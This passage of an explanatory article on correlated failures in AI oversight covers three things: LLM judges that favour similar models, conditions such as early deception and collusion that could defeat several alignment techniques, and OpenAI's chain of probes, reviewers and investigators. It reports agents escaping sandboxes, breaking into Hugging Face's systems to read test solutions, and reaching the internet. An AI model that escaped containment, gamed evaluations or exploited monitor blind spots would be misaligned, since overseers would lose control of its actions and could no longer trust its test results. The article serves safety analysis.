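A simulated labour market in the same study comes closer to measuring a joint rate. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés, about 20% got none. The comparison exaggerates how much the models share errors, because every firm should reject an unqualified applicant. But it shows that the benefit of adding decision-makers can shrink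 quickly when they agree.

#### Judges that accept familiar errors

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which corrects for the agreement that accurate models would have anyway:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent and spread their errors evenly over the three wrong options, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3 = 81.3% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813) = 0.46. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version compares the probabilities the models give to every option, so it also reflects their confidence.

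The researchers then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. This held after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

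Kim and colleagues found the same tendency and explained it. A judge without the correct answer compares a response with the answer it would have given, so it accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. A judge from the same model family as an agent could therefore be weakest at checking the actions that the agent gets wrong. Neither study tested this on agents' actions.

Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes on both collections of questions. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The researchers note that they have not shown its cause and that they tested only multiple-choice questions. The models in both studies date from mid-2025 or earlier.

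If the trend continues, two better judges may jointly miss fewer dangerous actions, but the second will catch a smaller share of what the first misses. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of dangerous actions and the correlation between their misses (phi) is 0.2. They jointly miss 2.8%, so the second judge catches 72% of what the first misses. If better judges each miss 2% and phi is 0.5, they jointly miss 1.0%, and the second catches 49% of what the first misses. A team that estimated the benefit of a second judge from older models would overestimate it.

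### Conditions that defeat several alignment techniques

Before relying on detectors, developers try to train a model not to take harmful actions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether the techniques for doing this would fail under the same conditions. They compare the techniques using argument and published findings, without new experiments, and do not cover monitoring.

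They consider seven conditions:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, often in lost performance.
- **Capability jumps:** models become extremely capable, or improve in sudden leaps.
- **Early deception:** a model learns early in its development to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate against the people in charge.
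- **Emergent misalignment:** training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many others.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer is about as difficult as producing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** a model behaves well in training and dangerously in new situations.

The next table gives their verdicts, with a question mark where they are undecided.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
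|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours the better ones | Capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system rates outputs against written principles | All of the above, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor's labels train a stronger model | The same six as AI feedback |
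| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation, cost (?) |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | Early deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost, capability jumps (?), collusion (?) |
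| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, and training builds a stronger system from the results | Cost, bad generalisation |

This is a coverage matrix with yes or no instead of miss rates. The three techniques that developers can most easily add to current training methods share five of the seven conditions, so using all three would add much less protection than their number suggests. Bad generalisation could defeat every technique except Scientist AI.

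Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because few conditions defeat them, but they doubt that private developers will pay for them. They also think combining debate with representation engineering could be a large opportunity, if the two are compatible, because only bad generalisation clearly defeats both. This reasoning applies only to conditions under which one technique can make up for another's failure. Costs add up, so if debate turns out to be too expensive, developers won't use the pair either.

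The individual verdicts are open to dispute. For iterated amplification, the paper's table rules out early deception and collusion, but its discussion allows that both could occur. The paper also describes its analysis as highly exploratory. A shared condition reveals a possible common cause of failure, as a shared sensor does in a fault tree, but it does not show how often the condition will arise or how often the techniques would then fail.

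An agent that generalises badly could behave well in every test but dangerously in a new setting. If the developers trained the probe and the judge that monitor the agent on examples from those tests, the new setting would be unfamiliar to both monitors as well.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring after an incident in July 2026. Agents in an internal cybersecurity test exploited a previously unknown weakness in a package server to reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The agents then found a way into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and read test solutions there.

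The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named three safeguards: monitoring, alignment training, and security measures that limit what a model can reach. While a model is in training, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are isolated environments with restricted privileges and no live internet access. Once people use the model more widely, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

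The monitoring works in stages. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the version OpenAI published in October.

1. Activation probes screen the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, at the price of more false trips.
2. A language-model reviewer reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use in the cases that the probes flag.
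3. An investigating agent examines whatever the reviewer flags. It can read the available transcripts and run code to check the evidence.

Evidence of a serious problem goes to human responders. If they can't rule out a violation within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Activity from the most advanced training runs and OpenAI's internal coding agents goes straight to the reviewer, without going through the probes first.

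#### A chain of detectors

Unlike a set in which any detector can raise the alarm, a chain like this reports a fault to a person only if every stage flags it. One miss is therefore enough to lose the fault, as in a 2oo2 vote. As an invented example, suppose the probes and the reviewer each miss 10% of faults and the investigator misses 5%.

| Arrangement | Misses are independent | Misses overlap as much as possible |
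|---|---|---|
| Each stage passes cases to the next | 23% missed | 10% missed |
| Any of the three can raise the alarm | 0.05% missed | 5% missed |

Within the chain, it helps if the monitors miss the same faults, because the reviewer can't lose a fault that the probes have already missed. The higher miss rate is acceptable because the chain saves computing power and people's time and causes fewer false trips. The models that need more computing power examine only a small part of the activity, and people see only what three earlier checks have passed on. According to the August post, monitoring still uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

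The monitoring chain as a whole should be independent of the safeguards outside it, such as the sandbox, because it has to detect a model that gets out. A common cause could defeat both, for example if the agent gained access to the records that the monitors read. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend write-once storage for transcripts. This would remove that particular cause.

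OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the probes to further review. In the invented example, this reduces the chain's miss rate only from 23.1% to 22.6%. The sample is more useful for estimating how many faults the probes miss. If the reviewer found eight real faults in it, the probes would have let through about 160 that the reviewer could recognise. This estimate would leave out faults that both the probes and the reviewer miss, unless people also checked some of the cases.

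#### Two incidents and the missing rates

OpenAI has tested the new system by replaying recorded activity from the July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the developers built the system after studying that incident, so the replay is a weak test of how the monitors would do on an unfamiliar one.

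In the second case, a live incident in September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error in the domain name system, which translates internet names into addresses. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. One safeguard had failed, but another that used different evidence caught the fault. A response within 18 minutes may be fast enough to interrupt a long attack, but only a check before the action could stop a single command that deletes a database.

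The August post gives no miss rate for any single stage or for the stages combined, and one can't be calculated from two detected incidents. OpenAI calls safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star", and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Some of the data needed to estimate a joint failure rate may be obtainable. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its sandboxes or reach the live internet. If the company recorded, for each attempt, whether the sandbox held and whether the monitors raised an alert in time, it could count how often both failed on the same attempt.
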